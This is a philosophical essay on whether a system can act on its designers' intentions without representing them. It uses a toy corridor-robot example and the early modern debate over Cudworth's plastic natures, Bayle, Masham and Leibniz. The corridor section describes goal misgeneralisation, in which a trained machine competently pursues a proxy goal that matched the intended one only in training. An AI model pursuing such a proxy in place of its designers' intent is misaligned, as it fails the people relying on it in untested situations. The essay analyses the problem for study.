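# Can a System Act on Its Designers' Intentions Without Representing Them?

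## What is it to act on an intention, and what is it to represent one?

A machine can do what its makers wanted without containing anything that represents what they wanted. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and nobody thinks it holds a record of anyone's wish for a warm room. People have long asked how far such cases extend. In 1678 the English philosopher Ralph Cudworth proposed that something shapes plants and animals towards ends it knows nothing about, and Pierre Bayle, Jean Le Clerc and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz joined the dispute that followed. Biologists later faced the same problem when studying instinct, as did engineers working on automatic control. It has become pressing with machines that learn from examples, because their makers never write down the rule that the machines end up following.

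Two questions are often confused: whether behaviour that serves a purpose requires an inner state that stands for the purpose, and whether anybody can vouch for a machine that lacks such a state. Defining two terms helps to separate them. The *designers' intention* is what the makers of a system want it to bring about, including in cases they did not list. A *goal* is a state of affairs towards which behaviour is directed, and it may or may not be what the designers intended.

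### Accident, design and guidance

A gust of wind that slams a window shut just before it rains does what the householder wanted, but only by luck, and the next gust may blow the window open. Outcomes alone are therefore poor evidence of purpose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives an extreme case in which a black hole replaces the cheese in a mouse's maze. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it turns, so random wandering works as well as the best possible plan.

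A pocket calculator's answers agree with arithmetic because engineers designed its circuits to make them agree. But the calculator does not find 2 + 2 by looking up a rule that gives 4, as Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, using an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The agreement is no accident, but the engineers' intention is part of the device's history and not one of its working parts. Evolution and training can produce the same arrangement. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes the objectives a system was designed or selected for from the goals the system itself has. Its example of the former without the latter is insects, which sustain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, a case of what Dennett calls "competence without comprehension".

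W. V. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes it truly, but guides behaviour only if it helps cause it. Suppose two groups of boys learn English from two different grammar books that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit all of them, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it. Both grammars also fit native speakers, but neither guides them.

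Quine also required that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it, which is too much to ask of a mouse or a robot. We can drop that requirement and keep the causal part of his idea, that an intention guides a system when an inner state represents the intention and makes the system behave as it does. His distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by one has no separate category for the calculator, whose behaviour fits arithmetic for a very good reason although no stored rule guides it. Most of the dispute about purpose without knowledge concerns systems like this.

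### What makes an inner state a representation

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and is used by the system in its place. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* lists nearly the same features, called information, misrepresentation and use, and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition.

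Representing something involves carrying information about it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) measures this information as mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire if seeing smoke makes fire less surprising.

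Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, though. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) observes that smoke does not represent fire "in any meaningful way", and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a system can share a great deal of mutual information with a variable and have no state that represents it. Mutual information is also symmetrical (fire carries just as much information about smoke), whereas representation runs one way. Tree rings show that representation also needs something to read the information. They carry information about the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them, as Martínez (2025) remarks in *Mental Representation*. A forester can use the rings as a representation, but they represent nothing for the tree.

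It is hard to explain how a representation can be false. Martínez considers a toy theory, which nobody has held, in which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red lamp. The theory implies that the state means "a red wall, or a white one lit red", so it can never be false. The most popular solution appeals to function. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but their function is to pump, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate red walls is wrong when the white wall causes it.

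Error matters because it explains failures. Harding imagines a language program that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the program mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state inside the program can misrepresent a word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly attributes a network's incorrect label to its wrongly treating two inputs as the same.

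Yetman leaves error out of his own conditions for representation. He points out that a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would, while a perfect map held the wrong way round leads to consistent failure. So accuracy does not guarantee success, nor inaccuracy failure. That is right, but the first example depends on our being able to call the map mostly wrong. It counts against the claim that errors explain failures by themselves, but not against the weaker requirement that error be possible. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state and cannot be false. The obvious reply is that the same state in the knower's head could have occurred when the facts were different, and nobody would then have called it knowledge.

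Representations also differ in how the system holds them. Spitzer takes over three kinds from Dennett:

- An *explicit* representation is physically present in the system, which can read it and use it. A calculator that worked from a stored table of sums would represent those sums explicitly.
- An *implicit* representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
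- A *tacit* representation is whatever gives the system its knack, such as the wiring of the ordinary calculator.

Spitzer argues that tacit representation is genuine. She relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a representation must carry information and have the function of carrying it, and she holds that the calculator's wiring does both. But she also grants that the calculator never consults its wiring, so one of the three marks is missing. Her wider premise, that anything which conveys information is a representation, would make almost every working part of almost every device a representation. It seems better to call such representation *merely attributed*, meaning that an observer describes the calculator as if it held the rules of arithmetic because the description predicts its answers. Such attributions are useful, but they are very easy to make. Ngo notes that practically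 any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function, or scoring of outcomes.

### Three machines in a corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. A robot starts in cell 3 with a low battery, and its designers want it to be charged. Throughout training, the charging dock is in cell 5. A small lamp, the beacon, sits on the dock and has its own battery. Three quite different machines would pass this training.

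Machine A always moves right. It goes from cell 3 to 4 to 5 and stays there, pressed against the wall. Machine B stores the number 5, keeps a count *x* of the cell it is in, and moves to reduce the distance |5 − *x*|, which falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Machine C stores nothing. It has a light sensor on each side, turns towards the brighter side and drives. All three make the same two moves and get charged.

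| Machine | Training: working dock in cell 5 | Working dock in cell 1 | Dock in cell 5, no power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always moves right | charged | stops in cell 5, not charged | reaches dock, not charged |
| B: stores 5, reduces distance | charged | stops in cell 5, not charged | reaches dock, not charged |
| C: turns towards beacon | charged | charged | reaches dock, not charged |

C behaves differently from the other two machines when the dock is moved, but all three fail when the dock loses power. The designers would presumably want the robot to call for help or look for another socket, and each of these machines just sits there.

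In a corridor of this length, A and B behave alike from any starting cell. If two cells are added on the right, A runs on to cell 7 and B stops at 5. A quicker way to tell them apart is to overwrite the 5 stored in B with a 2, after which B drives to cell 2. Yetman recommends tests of this kind, in which the experimenter alters a state and checks whether behaviour changes as the state's supposed content would predict. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. Reversing A's motor would send it to the other wall, but A contains no number that could be changed to make it stop at cell 2. Anyone who says that A "is trying to reach cell 5" is attributing a goal that A does not store.

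B has two registers. One holds the count *x*, which represents the world. If a wheel slips, the count may be 4 while the robot is still in cell 3, and the count is then false. The other holds the number 5, which represents a goal. Martínez calls the first kind of content *indicative*, because it informs, and the second *imperative*, because it is there to make something happen. A command cannot be false, but it can be one that should not be obeyed, as the 5 is once the dock moves. So B does represent a goal, but it is the wrong one. B's goal is "be in cell 5", whereas the designers meant "be charged", and no training run could have shown the difference. When training produces a machine like B, researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new circumstances, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

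The information measure shows that storing a goal is different from having information about the world. Suppose the dock is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 5, which makes one bit of uncertainty. B's stored number is 5 in both cases, so it carries zero bits about the dock. C's sensors distinguish the two cases, so they carry the full bit. B is the only one of the three machines that represents a goal, but it has no more information about the dock than A, which has no inner record of anything.

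People have argued about whether crickets represent anything, and the same question applies to C. A female cricket finds a male by turning towards his song, and work by the robotics researcher Barbara Webb suggests that the cricket needs no map or plan to do this. The cricket's tracheal tube passes on sound of the right frequency, and each burst of song triggers another turn and a short run. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Spitzer quotes, concludes that crickets manage this without "anything really worth calling internal representations". Spitzer replies that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

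A better case for C is that its sensor reading carries information about which side the beacon is on, the wheels respond to the reading, and a decoy lamp would make it wrong. People with a liberal view of representation will accept this as enough. On a stricter view, which Martínez also describes, talk of content must explain something extra, and here "the dock is to the left" seems to add nothing to "the left sensor is brighter". *What does it mean to represent?* further requires that a representation be able to stand for a thing in its absence. C fails this requirement, because nothing about the dock remains in the machine once the beacon is switched off. Whether C represents anything is disputable and may remain so. But even on the liberal view, C has only a fleeting state that amounts to "light on the left, go left", which doesn't represent being at the dock, let alone being charged.

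None of the three machines represents what its designers meant, either. That would be different from representing the right goal. A fourth machine might represent the right goal by measuring its own charge and acting to raise it, yet have no state about its designers. A fifth might store the sentence "the designers want the battery full". That sentence reports a fact about some people, and it won't move the machine unless something else in the machine connects it to the motors.

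Outside a toy corridor, we can't read a machine's goal from a register, so it is much less clear which goal it has. The training runs fit "be in cell 5", "be at the right-hand wall", "be at the light", "be at the dock" and "be charged" equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point about the mouse in their example, which might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It might even be aware only of looking for something yellow and still be directed towards cheese, much as C heads for a dock by heading for a lamp. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The corridor supports the narrower conclusion that behaviour in a fixed set of circumstances leaves several goals open, and that each new circumstance can rule some of them out.

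A system is *aligned* if it acts as its designers intend, in untested circumstances as well as tested ones. None of the three machines meets that standard, including C. *Certification* is a justified public statement that a system has a stated property over a stated range of conditions, and it can claim much less than alignment. An inspector could certify that C, starting from cell 3, reaches a lit beacon anywhere in a five-cell corridor with no other lamp in it, because the dock can only be in five places and the inspector could test them all in an afternoon. To certify that C will be charged, the inspector would also have to vouch for the dock's electricity supply.

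## Can an agent that knows nothing of an end be directed to it?

Ralph Cudworth thought that animals' bodies were too well arranged to be accidents, but he doubted that God assembled each one personally. In the conclusion of Chapter III of his *True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678), he therefore proposed that God leaves the work to a subordinate, which he called "Plastick Nature" ("plastic" then meant "giving shape"). A plastic nature is alive but has no body, and it forms plants and animals for ends that it neither intends nor understands. Cudworth took from the ancient philosopher Plotinus the formula that such a thing "doth not Know, but only Do".

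### Ruling out the alternatives

Cudworth argued by elimination, first rejecting the explanation that order comes from matter moving without guidance. René Descartes and his followers, the Cartesians, hoped to explain bodies entirely by particles that push one another according to laws of motion. Cudworth, borrowing a comparison from Aristotle, said this was like a carpenter explaining a carving by reporting that his chisel happened to land here and there. A real carpenter would say that he directed the chisel and explain why. Likewise, Cudworth thought the usefulness of the heart's valves explains them better than any account of where the fluid in the seed happened to flow.

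He also rejected the idea that God makes everything directly, down to "every Gnat and Fly". He thought such drudgery was beneath God, just as it would be beneath the king of Persia to do all his servants' work. The way animals develop gave him better evidence. Embryos grow slowly and some turn out malformed, whereas an omnipotent maker could finish in a moment and would never fail. He wrote that these "Errors and Bungles" happen when the matter is unsuitable and resists, so matter must be able to defeat whatever shapes it.

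Cudworth dealt with two other candidates more quickly. He said nobody believes that angels or lesser spirits alone run all of nature so regularly. He also argued that God could not simply issue a law, because a stone can't obey a command and something has to make it fall. He told the Cartesians that either their laws of motion carried themselves out, which he found absurd, or God had to move every atom, which they did not want to say. He concluded that their laws were a plastic nature under another name, and that if such a thing could govern the motion of matter, it could also form a plant.

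The argument by elimination works only if its list is complete, and Leibniz would soon add another option, a machine that God built so well at the start that it needs no further agent. It is also unclear what causes the bungles. Cudworth blamed the matter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth* (2021) traces them to plastic nature itself, which is only a faint copy of the divine mind. Cudworth gave that reading some support when he said that a higher providence must often "supply the Defects" of plastic nature and sometimes overrule it, since it cannot choose or use discretion. This seems to mean that an agent can carry out a plan well without understanding it until something comes up that the plan did not provide for, and then someone who does understand it has to step in.

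### Musicians, bees and hatchets

Cudworth admitted that acting for an end without knowing it might seem "strange at the first sight", so he offered familiar cases. If someone jogs a sleeping musician and sings him the opening words of a song he knows, the musician will carry on to the end, perhaps before he is properly awake. A lutenist plays the next note without thinking about the rules of harmony. Bees build hexagonal cells and spiders spin webs without deliberating. Cudworth argued that if they understood what they were doing and still never had to stop and think, their intellects would be far better than ours, which is plainly false. He concluded that instinct is "a kind of Fate upon them".

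Cudworth took another comparison from Aristotle, in which an architect understands the reasons for a building while the manual workman puts it up out of habit. In his version, God is the architect and plastic nature is the workman. He also compared plastic nature to printer's type, which can print good philosophy without understanding a word of it, and to a hatchet, which serves the carpenter's purposes but has none of its own.

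These cases don't all help Cudworth equally. The type and the hatchet know nothing, but they do nothing until somebody uses them. The workman, the bee and the musician act by themselves, but each has some awareness. The workman knows that he is laying bricks, and Cudworth allowed that people generally take animals to be conscious of what they do by instinct. He denied that plastic nature had even this awareness, so he needed an example of something both active and wholly unaware. His best candidates were breathing and the heartbeat, which continue while we sleep. But Descartes had explained the heart as a mechanism. Cudworth replied that experiments had shown the heartbeat to be a muscular contraction, but this does not show that anything immaterial causes it.

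Habit presents a further difficulty because the musician once had to pay attention to learn the song. Cudworth acknowledged that we acquire habits by teaching and practice, whereas nature is untaught, although God always inwardly prompts it. His example therefore shows that a skill can outlast the thinking that went into it, but not that a skill can begin without any thinking. Cudworth was content with this because he believed that the knowledge was there at the beginning, in God, but an atheist would not grant him that.

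It is also unclear how much a plastic nature is supposed to know. Cudworth insisted that whatever forms an animal must contain "the complete Model or Platform of the whole Organick Body". He reasoned that separate bits of matter cannot confer with one another, so a single thing has to direct the eye, the ear and the veins together. Elsewhere he granted plastic nature a "Dull and Obscure Idea" of what it stamps on matter. So it apparently has a plan of the body, but it does not understand why the body should have this form and is not clearly conscious of making it. In this respect it is like the robot that stored the number of a cell in the corridor but had no information about why anybody would want it to go there.

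### The principle that a doer must know how

Arnold Geulincx, a Flemish philosopher in the Cartesian tradition who died in 1669, held that if you do not know how to do a thing, you do not do it. This principle rules out an agent that acts toward an end it knows nothing of. His main example was the human body. When a woman decides to raise her arm, it goes up, but she does not know which nerves and muscles must work, or in what order. By Geulincx's principle, she does not raise it. She only wills it to rise, and God, who knows how arms work, moves it on that occasion.

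This is a version of *occasionalism*, the doctrine that God is the only true cause and that created things provide the occasions on which he acts. On this view, God also does the heating when fire heats something, because fire knows even less about heating than people know about how their arms move. Nicolas Malebranche, the best-known occasionalist, also appealed to our ignorance of how our limbs move. One of his other arguments was that we can find no necessary connection between any two events, except between God's willing something and its happening.

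Cudworth noticed the same ignorance but concluded that souls do things they are not aware of. His example was a geometer who traces a triangle in the dust, unaware of how he first forms the figure in his brain. Geulincx would infer that the geometer does not form it. The example cannot settle the disagreement, since both men accepted that the geometer lacks this knowledge.

Geulincx's principle owes some of its appeal to an ambiguity. Knowing how to play the lute usually means being able to play it, and in that sense a lutenist who cannot describe her own tendons still knows how. The principle requires a more demanding sense, knowing how the action is brought about, and by that standard people do almost nothing that they think they do. Occasionalists accepted that consequence. A weaker principle is easier to believe, that when something serves a purpose, somebody who knew the purpose must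 be responsible for it. Cudworth accepted this one and based his whole argument against unguided matter on it. He and Geulincx could agree that the purposes in nature are God's, but they differed over whether anything besides God has the power to carry them out.

Malebranche also had an answer to the bungles. He held that God acts through a few simple, general laws and does not suspend them to prevent a malformed birth, because making exceptions would be less worthy of him. Malformed births are therefore good evidence against a God who fits each action to each case, but not against the God Malebranche believed in.

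### Bayle and Le Clerc, 1704 to 1706

Cudworth's theory reached French readers in 1703, when the Protestant theologian Jean Le Clerc began publishing long extracts from Cudworth's book in his journal, the *Bibliothèque Choisie*. Adrian Mihai, of the University of Cambridge, quotes Le Clerc's account of the plastic principle from that year. Le Clerc could not define the principle exactly, because he knew it only by its effects. He could say only that it is active in itself, links soul and body, and does not know the ends of its actions. Cudworth had denied that plastic nature was an "occult quality", a name that covers up ignorance of a cause, and Le Clerc's admission made that denial harder to maintain.

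Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher living in Rotterdam, could not read English and knew Cudworth only through these extracts. De Tommaso (2024), in *The Debate on Plastic Natures in the Correspondence between Masham and Leibniz*, reconstructs what followed from the journals and letters. Bayle raised his objection in the *Continuation des Pensées diverses*, which bears the date 1705 but was circulating by August 1704. His target was a common argument against atheism, which runs roughly as follows:

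1. Nothing that lacks knowledge can produce orderly works such as plants and animals.
2. Matter lacks knowledge.
3. Therefore matter did not produce plants and animals by itself.

Cudworth had given up the first premise, since his plastic natures produce such works without knowing anything. An atheist can then give it up too, and ask why matter can't organise an embryo without knowing what it is doing if a plastic nature can.

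Duchesneau, a historian of the life sciences, calls Bayle a defender of occasionalism, and Bayle did sympathise with something like Geulincx's principle. But Bayle's objection does not depend on that principle being true, so refuting Geulincx would not have answered it. He was using a recognised method of debate, drawing unwelcome consequences from an opponent's own views. He needed only to show that the argument against atheism required the first premise and that Cudworth had abandoned it.

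Le Clerc replied that God has a plan and that the subordinates who carry it out need not understand it. He wrote that plastic natures are "nothing more than instruments in the hands of God" and have only the strength God has given them. The atheist's matter has no such maker. The reply appeared in the *Bibliothèque Choisie* in 1705, but Bayle evidently saw it early, because he answered it in another journal in August 1704.

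Bayle's answer depended on the meaning of the word "instrument". A building site has passive tools and active workers, and the workers are genuine causes of the building. If plastic natures are like tools, and move only when God moves them, then God is the sole immediate cause of every birth, and Cudworth's theory is no different from the Cartesian one he meant to replace. If they are like workers, they produce order by their own power without knowledge, and the atheist can ask his question again. The dilemma was well aimed, because Cudworth had compared plastic nature both to a hatchet and to a workman.

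Bayle added that making the agent immaterial did not help. He thought it was easier to understand how one body could move another with a force that God gave it than how a thing with no body could move particles of matter and put them in order.

Le Clerc returned to the question in the sixth volume of his journal. He said that God is the author of the order by which plastic nature works, whereas the atheist's matter moves of its own accord, with no cause to regulate it and nobody to give it the power to move regularly. He suggested that Bayle had not thought enough about the question and that the novelty of the ideas had confused him. This reply is nearly the same as his earlier one, but it puts more weight on where plastic natures got their powers and less on what God does with them afterwards. Le Clerc was still publishing extracts from Cudworth in 1706. Bayle came back to plastic natures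 in his last book, which he wrote against Le Clerc, and died that December without changing his mind.

### Damaris Masham's defence of her father

Damaris Masham, Cudworth's daughter and a philosopher herself, had sent Le Clerc her father's works. Early in 1705 she also sent him a reply to Bayle. Le Clerc decided not to print it, hoping Bayle would reconsider, and it is now lost. But she set out her arguments again in a letter to Leibniz of 20 October 1705, which De Tommaso examines in detail.

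Masham divided the making of an animal into the idea of the work and the power to carry it out. She complained that Bayle had portrayed her father as claiming that creatures could produce excellent works without any knowledge being involved. In fact, her father had given them only the "pow'r to execute the ideas of a perfect mind", and the ideas remained God's.

She then distinguished two things Bayle might mean by saying that an agent without knowledge needs perpetual direction. He might mean that God himself immediately causes every effect, which Cudworth denied. Or he might mean that God's ideas always determine what plastic natures do, which Cudworth could accept. Bayle's dilemma assumes that an agent under constant direction does nothing itself, which is true only in the first sense. A violinist who plays exactly what is in the score follows the composer's direction at every note, but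 she does all the playing, and the composer need not be alive.

Masham also accused Bayle of begging the question, because he had asserted without proof that an agent lacking knowledge could not work unless God moved it at every step. If Bayle just found the alternative inconceivable, she thought it enough to answer that other people did not, and she cited the examples of singers and dancers used by her father, Cudworth. She also corrected Bayle's history. Cudworth had not devised his theory against the occasionalists, since he did not read French and did not know that recent Cartesians made God the immediate cause of everything.

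Masham's distinction is the best reply anybody made to the first half of the dilemma, but it doesn't explain how an idea in God's mind determines what a plastic nature does inside a particular egg, where there is nothing like the violinist's score to follow. If God supplies each instruction as the work goes on, this begins to look like the continual intervention that Cudworth wanted to avoid. If the plastic nature carries the plan with it, as Cudworth's "complete Model" suggests he believed, the reply succeeds. But then some version of the idea is in the creature as well as in God, and Masham's division between having ideas and carrying them out no longer holds. Her remark about conceivability is weaker, because an atheist can equally say that he finds it easy to conceive of matter that organises itself.

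### Does it help that the maker knew?

Le Clerc in effect held that an ignorant agent can produce order so long as somebody with knowledge made it. Suppose two exactly similar plastic natures are each growing a fern. God made one of them, while the other has always existed and has no maker. If the one God made can work without his help from moment to moment, so can the other, since they have the same powers and the same plan. A maker's knowledge therefore explains at most why an agent with powers suited to the work exists, not how the agent does that work in ignorance.

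That is enough to clear Cudworth of inconsistency. Anyone who already believes in God can hold that God gave real powers and a plan to follow to agents that understand nothing, and Bayle's dilemma does not refute this. So an agent can be directed to an end it knows nothing about, provided the plan is somehow in the agent or reaches it.

An atheist, however, will ask what is wrong with supposing that the fern has no maker. Le Clerc's first reply referred to a supreme intelligence "whose existence has been demonstrated", so he was relying on some other proof of God. Cudworth answered that plastic nature depends on a mind as an echo depends on a voice, but this comparison already assumes that there was such a mind.

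Cudworth's defenders could have repaired the argument against atheism by amending its first premise to say that whatever produces orderly works either has knowledge or received its power from someone with knowledge. Clocks, printed books and songs learnt by heart all fit the amended premise. Bees and embryos are the cases in dispute, so they can't count as evidence for it. The defenders could still have argued that it would be extraordinary luck for something with no maker to have just the powers a fern needs. That may be a good argument, but it concerns only what is likely, whereas Cudworth had claimed that it was "utterly Unconceivable and Impossible" for such order to come constantly from the chance motion of matter.

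Le Clerc and Masham thus could no longer infer from a work's order that its immediate producer had knowledge, and so they lost a quick argument against atheism. If they put the plan into the plastic nature, they also had to explain why a body could not hold it equally well. For this, Cudworth gave them only his claim that separate parts of matter cannot confer with one another.

Bayle conceded less, since he was mostly arguing from other people's premises. He did grant that Cudworth had unknowingly laid himself open to the objection, and he told Pierre Coste, who carried messages between him and Masham, that he was criticising Le Clerc's extracts and not the book. His own alternative was hard to accept, though. Anyone who insists that the immediate cause of an orderly work must know how to produce it has to say that God builds honeycombs rather than bees, that God plays the lute rather than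 lutenists, and that God also produces every malformed calf.

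## Can a machine be built in advance to do everything its maker intends?

Leibniz agreed with Cudworth about the problem but rejected his solution. In May 1705, while Bayle and Le Clerc were still arguing, he published a short paper on plastic natures, which George Martin Duncan translated in *The Philosophical Works of Leibnitz* (1890). He accepted that the laws of mechanics alone could never form an animal from unorganised matter, and concluded that no animal ever starts out that way. He believed that God organised matter at the creation, so every animal already existed in a seed and ordinary pushes and collisions were enough to make it grow. He wrote that he did not need Cudworth's immaterial agents, and that they would not be enough for him anyway.

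Leibniz also had a reason from physics to do without plastic natures. Descartes held that a soul cannot add motion to the body but can redirect the "animal spirits", a fine fluid in the nerves. Leibniz believed he had shown that the total direction of motion is conserved as well. In modern notation, if two bodies have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂, the sum *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ stays the same when they collide. Velocity has a direction, so a soul that turned one particle to the left, with nothing recoiling to the right, would change the sum. A plastic nature would have to do this constantly to shape an embryo. Leibniz held that only a moving body ever changes the motion of another body. His argument shows that plastic natures would break a law he took to have no exceptions, but not that they are impossible. Cudworth thought the laws of motion themselves needed a plastic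 nature to carry them out, so he had no reason to grant that this law has no exceptions.

### Machines in their smallest parts

*Preformation* is the doctrine that living things grow from bodies that are already organised. According to Phemister's *The Souls of Seeds* (2015), Leibniz found some evidence for it in the work of the microscopists Jan Swammerdam, Marcello Malpighi and Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who had discovered tiny creatures and half-formed structures where nobody had suspected them. He took their observations to show that what we call birth is only the growth and transformation of an animal that already existed.

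Leibniz also claimed, though no microscope could confirm it, that the bodies of plants and animals are "machines even to their smallest parts", with smaller machines inside larger ones without end. A clock's wheels are working parts, but a speck of brass from one of them does no work of its own. He inferred that nature can neither make a living body from scratch nor wholly destroy it. He compared such a body to Harlequin, the comic servant of the Italian stage, whom nobody can finish undressing because he has another costume under each one. Phemister points out that this fits badly with Leibniz's usual view that anything with parts can break apart. A living body also constantly exchanges its matter, so it is unclear what makes it the same machine from one year to the next.

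The endless structure matters because it lets the body hold a plan of unlimited detail, but the plan also has to take effect. In "On Nature in Itself" (1698), Leibniz discussed the view of Johann Christoph Sturm, a German mathematician and physicist, that the movements we see today result from a command God gave once, long ago. Leibniz replied that a past command no longer exists and so can do nothing now, unless it left some lasting effect in things. Either God keeps repeating the command, or he made things that carry it out by their own nature.

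This partly fills a gap in Damaris Masham's defence of her father, which didn't explain how an idea in God's mind affects a particular egg. On Leibniz's account, the idea determined how God arranged the egg's parts at the creation, and it hasn't had to affect the egg since.

### Malebranche's seeds without souls

Malebranche also believed in preformation. He thought that a single apple seed contains apple trees, apples and further seeds, enough for "an infinite, or nearly infinite number of centuries". In his view, motion only enlarges the existing parts and changes their relative sizes, as when a bee larva becomes an adult. Phemister quotes his reason, which is that the general laws of motion are too simple to construct an organ, so collisions between particles could never give an embryo the lens of an eye if it did not already have one.

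Malebranche thought animals were machines without souls that objects set in motion. He argued that pain is God's punishment for sin and animals are innocent, so a just God would not give them souls with which to feel it.

Leibniz agreed that growth is wholly mechanical. In his fifth letter to the English philosopher Samuel Clarke, he wrote that an animal's organism "supposes a divine preformation" and that everything which follows is mechanical. But he disagreed with Malebranche about how much an animal can change as it grows. Leibniz thought that a caterpillar really becomes an animal of another kind when it turns into a butterfly. Malebranche thought this as silly as a mole turning into a blackbird. Phemister sees no reason why God could not have arranged such changes. If God foresaw every collision a seed would undergo, he could have set up the seed so that those collisions would later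 produce a lens. The seed would then contain only part of the plan, and the rest would be in the collisions.

Leibniz and Malebranche also disagreed about souls, which Leibniz put in every seed. It is hard to see why, since the mechanism works without them. Phemister considers whether a soul keeps the caterpillar and the butterfly the same animal, but notes that Leibniz's 1705 paper attributes this to the indestructible body. She finds a better reason in a 1687 letter to the theologian Antoine Arnauld, where Leibniz suggested that traces of the past and outlines of the future can exist in a thing only if something indivisible in it represents the whole universe at once. On this reading, a seed without a soul could not even be affected by what strikes it. The argument depends on Leibniz's own theory of causes, and Malebranche could have rejected it without giving up anything he said about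 seeds.

Embryologists have since found that organs form gradually in tissue that does not yet contain them, so both men were wrong about the seed. Their larger question was whether a maker can build a whole course of behaviour into a body in advance, and the answer doesn't depend on embryology.

### A ship with no pilot

Bayle had attacked this larger claim in 1702, before the quarrel over Cudworth began, in Note L to the article "Rorarius" in his *Dictionnaire historique et critique*. The quotations below from his exchange with Leibniz come from Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (Leibniz and Bayle, 2017).

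Bayle asked his readers to imagine a ship that senses nothing, knows nothing and has nobody steering it, not even God. For years it avoids rocks and currents, anchors in the right places and reaches harbour exactly when it needs shelter. He expected people to say that even God could not give a ship this ability, because a ship is not the kind of thing that can have it. Yet he said that Leibniz credited the human body with something even more astonishing.

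Bayle then applied Leibniz's system to Julius Caesar. Leibniz held that Caesar's soul never acted on his body, so if God had destroyed the soul the day after creating it, the body would still have gone to the Senate at the same time and spoken the same words. Bayle clearly thought this absurd. Leibniz wrote in his private notes, "There's nothing strange about that." He argued that a good enough craftsman could build an automaton to do a servant's work for years, and that a man's body is such an automaton with respect to his mind.

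Leibniz agreed that the ship is impossible if Bayle meant that God gives it a special power of finding its way with no mechanism behind it, because nothing about the ship would then explain its success. But he argued that an unmanned ship sometimes drifts safely into port, and that nothing prevents the same ship from doing so on every voyage, by what he called "happy accidents". There would be many of these accidents, but finitely many, and a powerful enough mind could predict them. It could then work out, as a problem in geometry and mechanics, how to build the ship and when, where and how to launch it.

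In the public version of his reply, Leibniz supported this by saying there was no doubt that a man could build a machine to walk about a town for a time, "turning precisely at the corners of certain streets". A greater but still limited mind could provide for far more obstacles. If the world consisted of finitely many atoms obeying mechanical laws, some finite mind could predict everything that would happen in it over a given period, and could build both Bayle's ship and a body that passed for a man. Leibniz thought these feats differed from building the street-walking machine only in degree.

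This is a good argument against Bayle's claim that the ship is impossible. It moves from a case Bayle had to accept to a harder one of the same kind, and Bayle did not say at what point more skill would stop helping. But Leibniz rejected atoms and thought that every portion of matter is infinitely divided. On that view, no finite craftsman could foresee everything, so the argument needs God.

### What the maker has to know beforehand

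Suppose the walking machine has to get from a market to a church. Its maker has measured the streets and sets it to take 200 paces, turn left, take 90 more and stop. The machine turns after 200 paces without detecting the corner. If a cart is in its way, it walks into the cart unless the maker knew the cart would be there and built in a detour. Such a machine does what its maker wants only if the maker has left nothing out.

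Foresight also reduces how much the machine has to contain. Suppose that one of two things may happen at each of ten points along the route, and that each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations calls for a different course. A maker who knows which combination will occur needs to build in only one course, while a maker who doesn't must provide for all of them or find some general way for the machine to respond as it goes. Leibniz's God also made bodies that react to their surroundings, since light and sound act on the eyes and ears, but he needed to build in only one course because he knew in advance every push they would receive.

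In his private notes, Leibniz made the task even easier by observing that God can arrange the accidents to suit the ship as well as the ship to suit the accidents. This weakens the example in one respect, because someone who controls the winds can bring a raft to port even if it isn't cleverly built. Leibniz seems to have accepted this, and ended up preferring the picture of a ferry that crosses a river attached to a rope. He also said that if every other body vanished, any single point of matter would leave its appointed path and go off in a straight line. So while the walking machine contains its whole route to the church, much of what guides Caesar's legs to the Senate lies in the rest of the world, which God arranged at the same time.

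The maker must also stick to the plan. In 1697 Bayle asked how a dog's soul could pass by its own nature from pleasure to pain at the moment somebody hits the dog with a stick. Leibniz answered in his notes that God knew the blow was coming and gave the soul a nature that would produce the pain at that moment. He added that if God "had changed his mind", which he thought impossible, and had stopped the blow without altering the soul, the dog would still have felt the pain.

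Preformed bodies have the same limitation. Leibniz compared the body to an alarm clock, a servant that needs no signal from us because somebody has already set it. But if the owner decides during the night to sleep late, the clock still rings at the time set in the evening. Leibniz could reply that God foresaw every time Caesar would change his mind and built his body accordingly, and he remarked that human volitions are not even very numerous. This covers Caesar's changes of mind, but not the builder's. A God who knows everything from the start would never want to change his mind, but a human craftsman often does.

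Leibniz's God has thought of every case, so his machines never have to go beyond what he provided for. Their success would not show that any machine can handle a case its maker did not foresee.

### Caesar's soul and Caesar's legs

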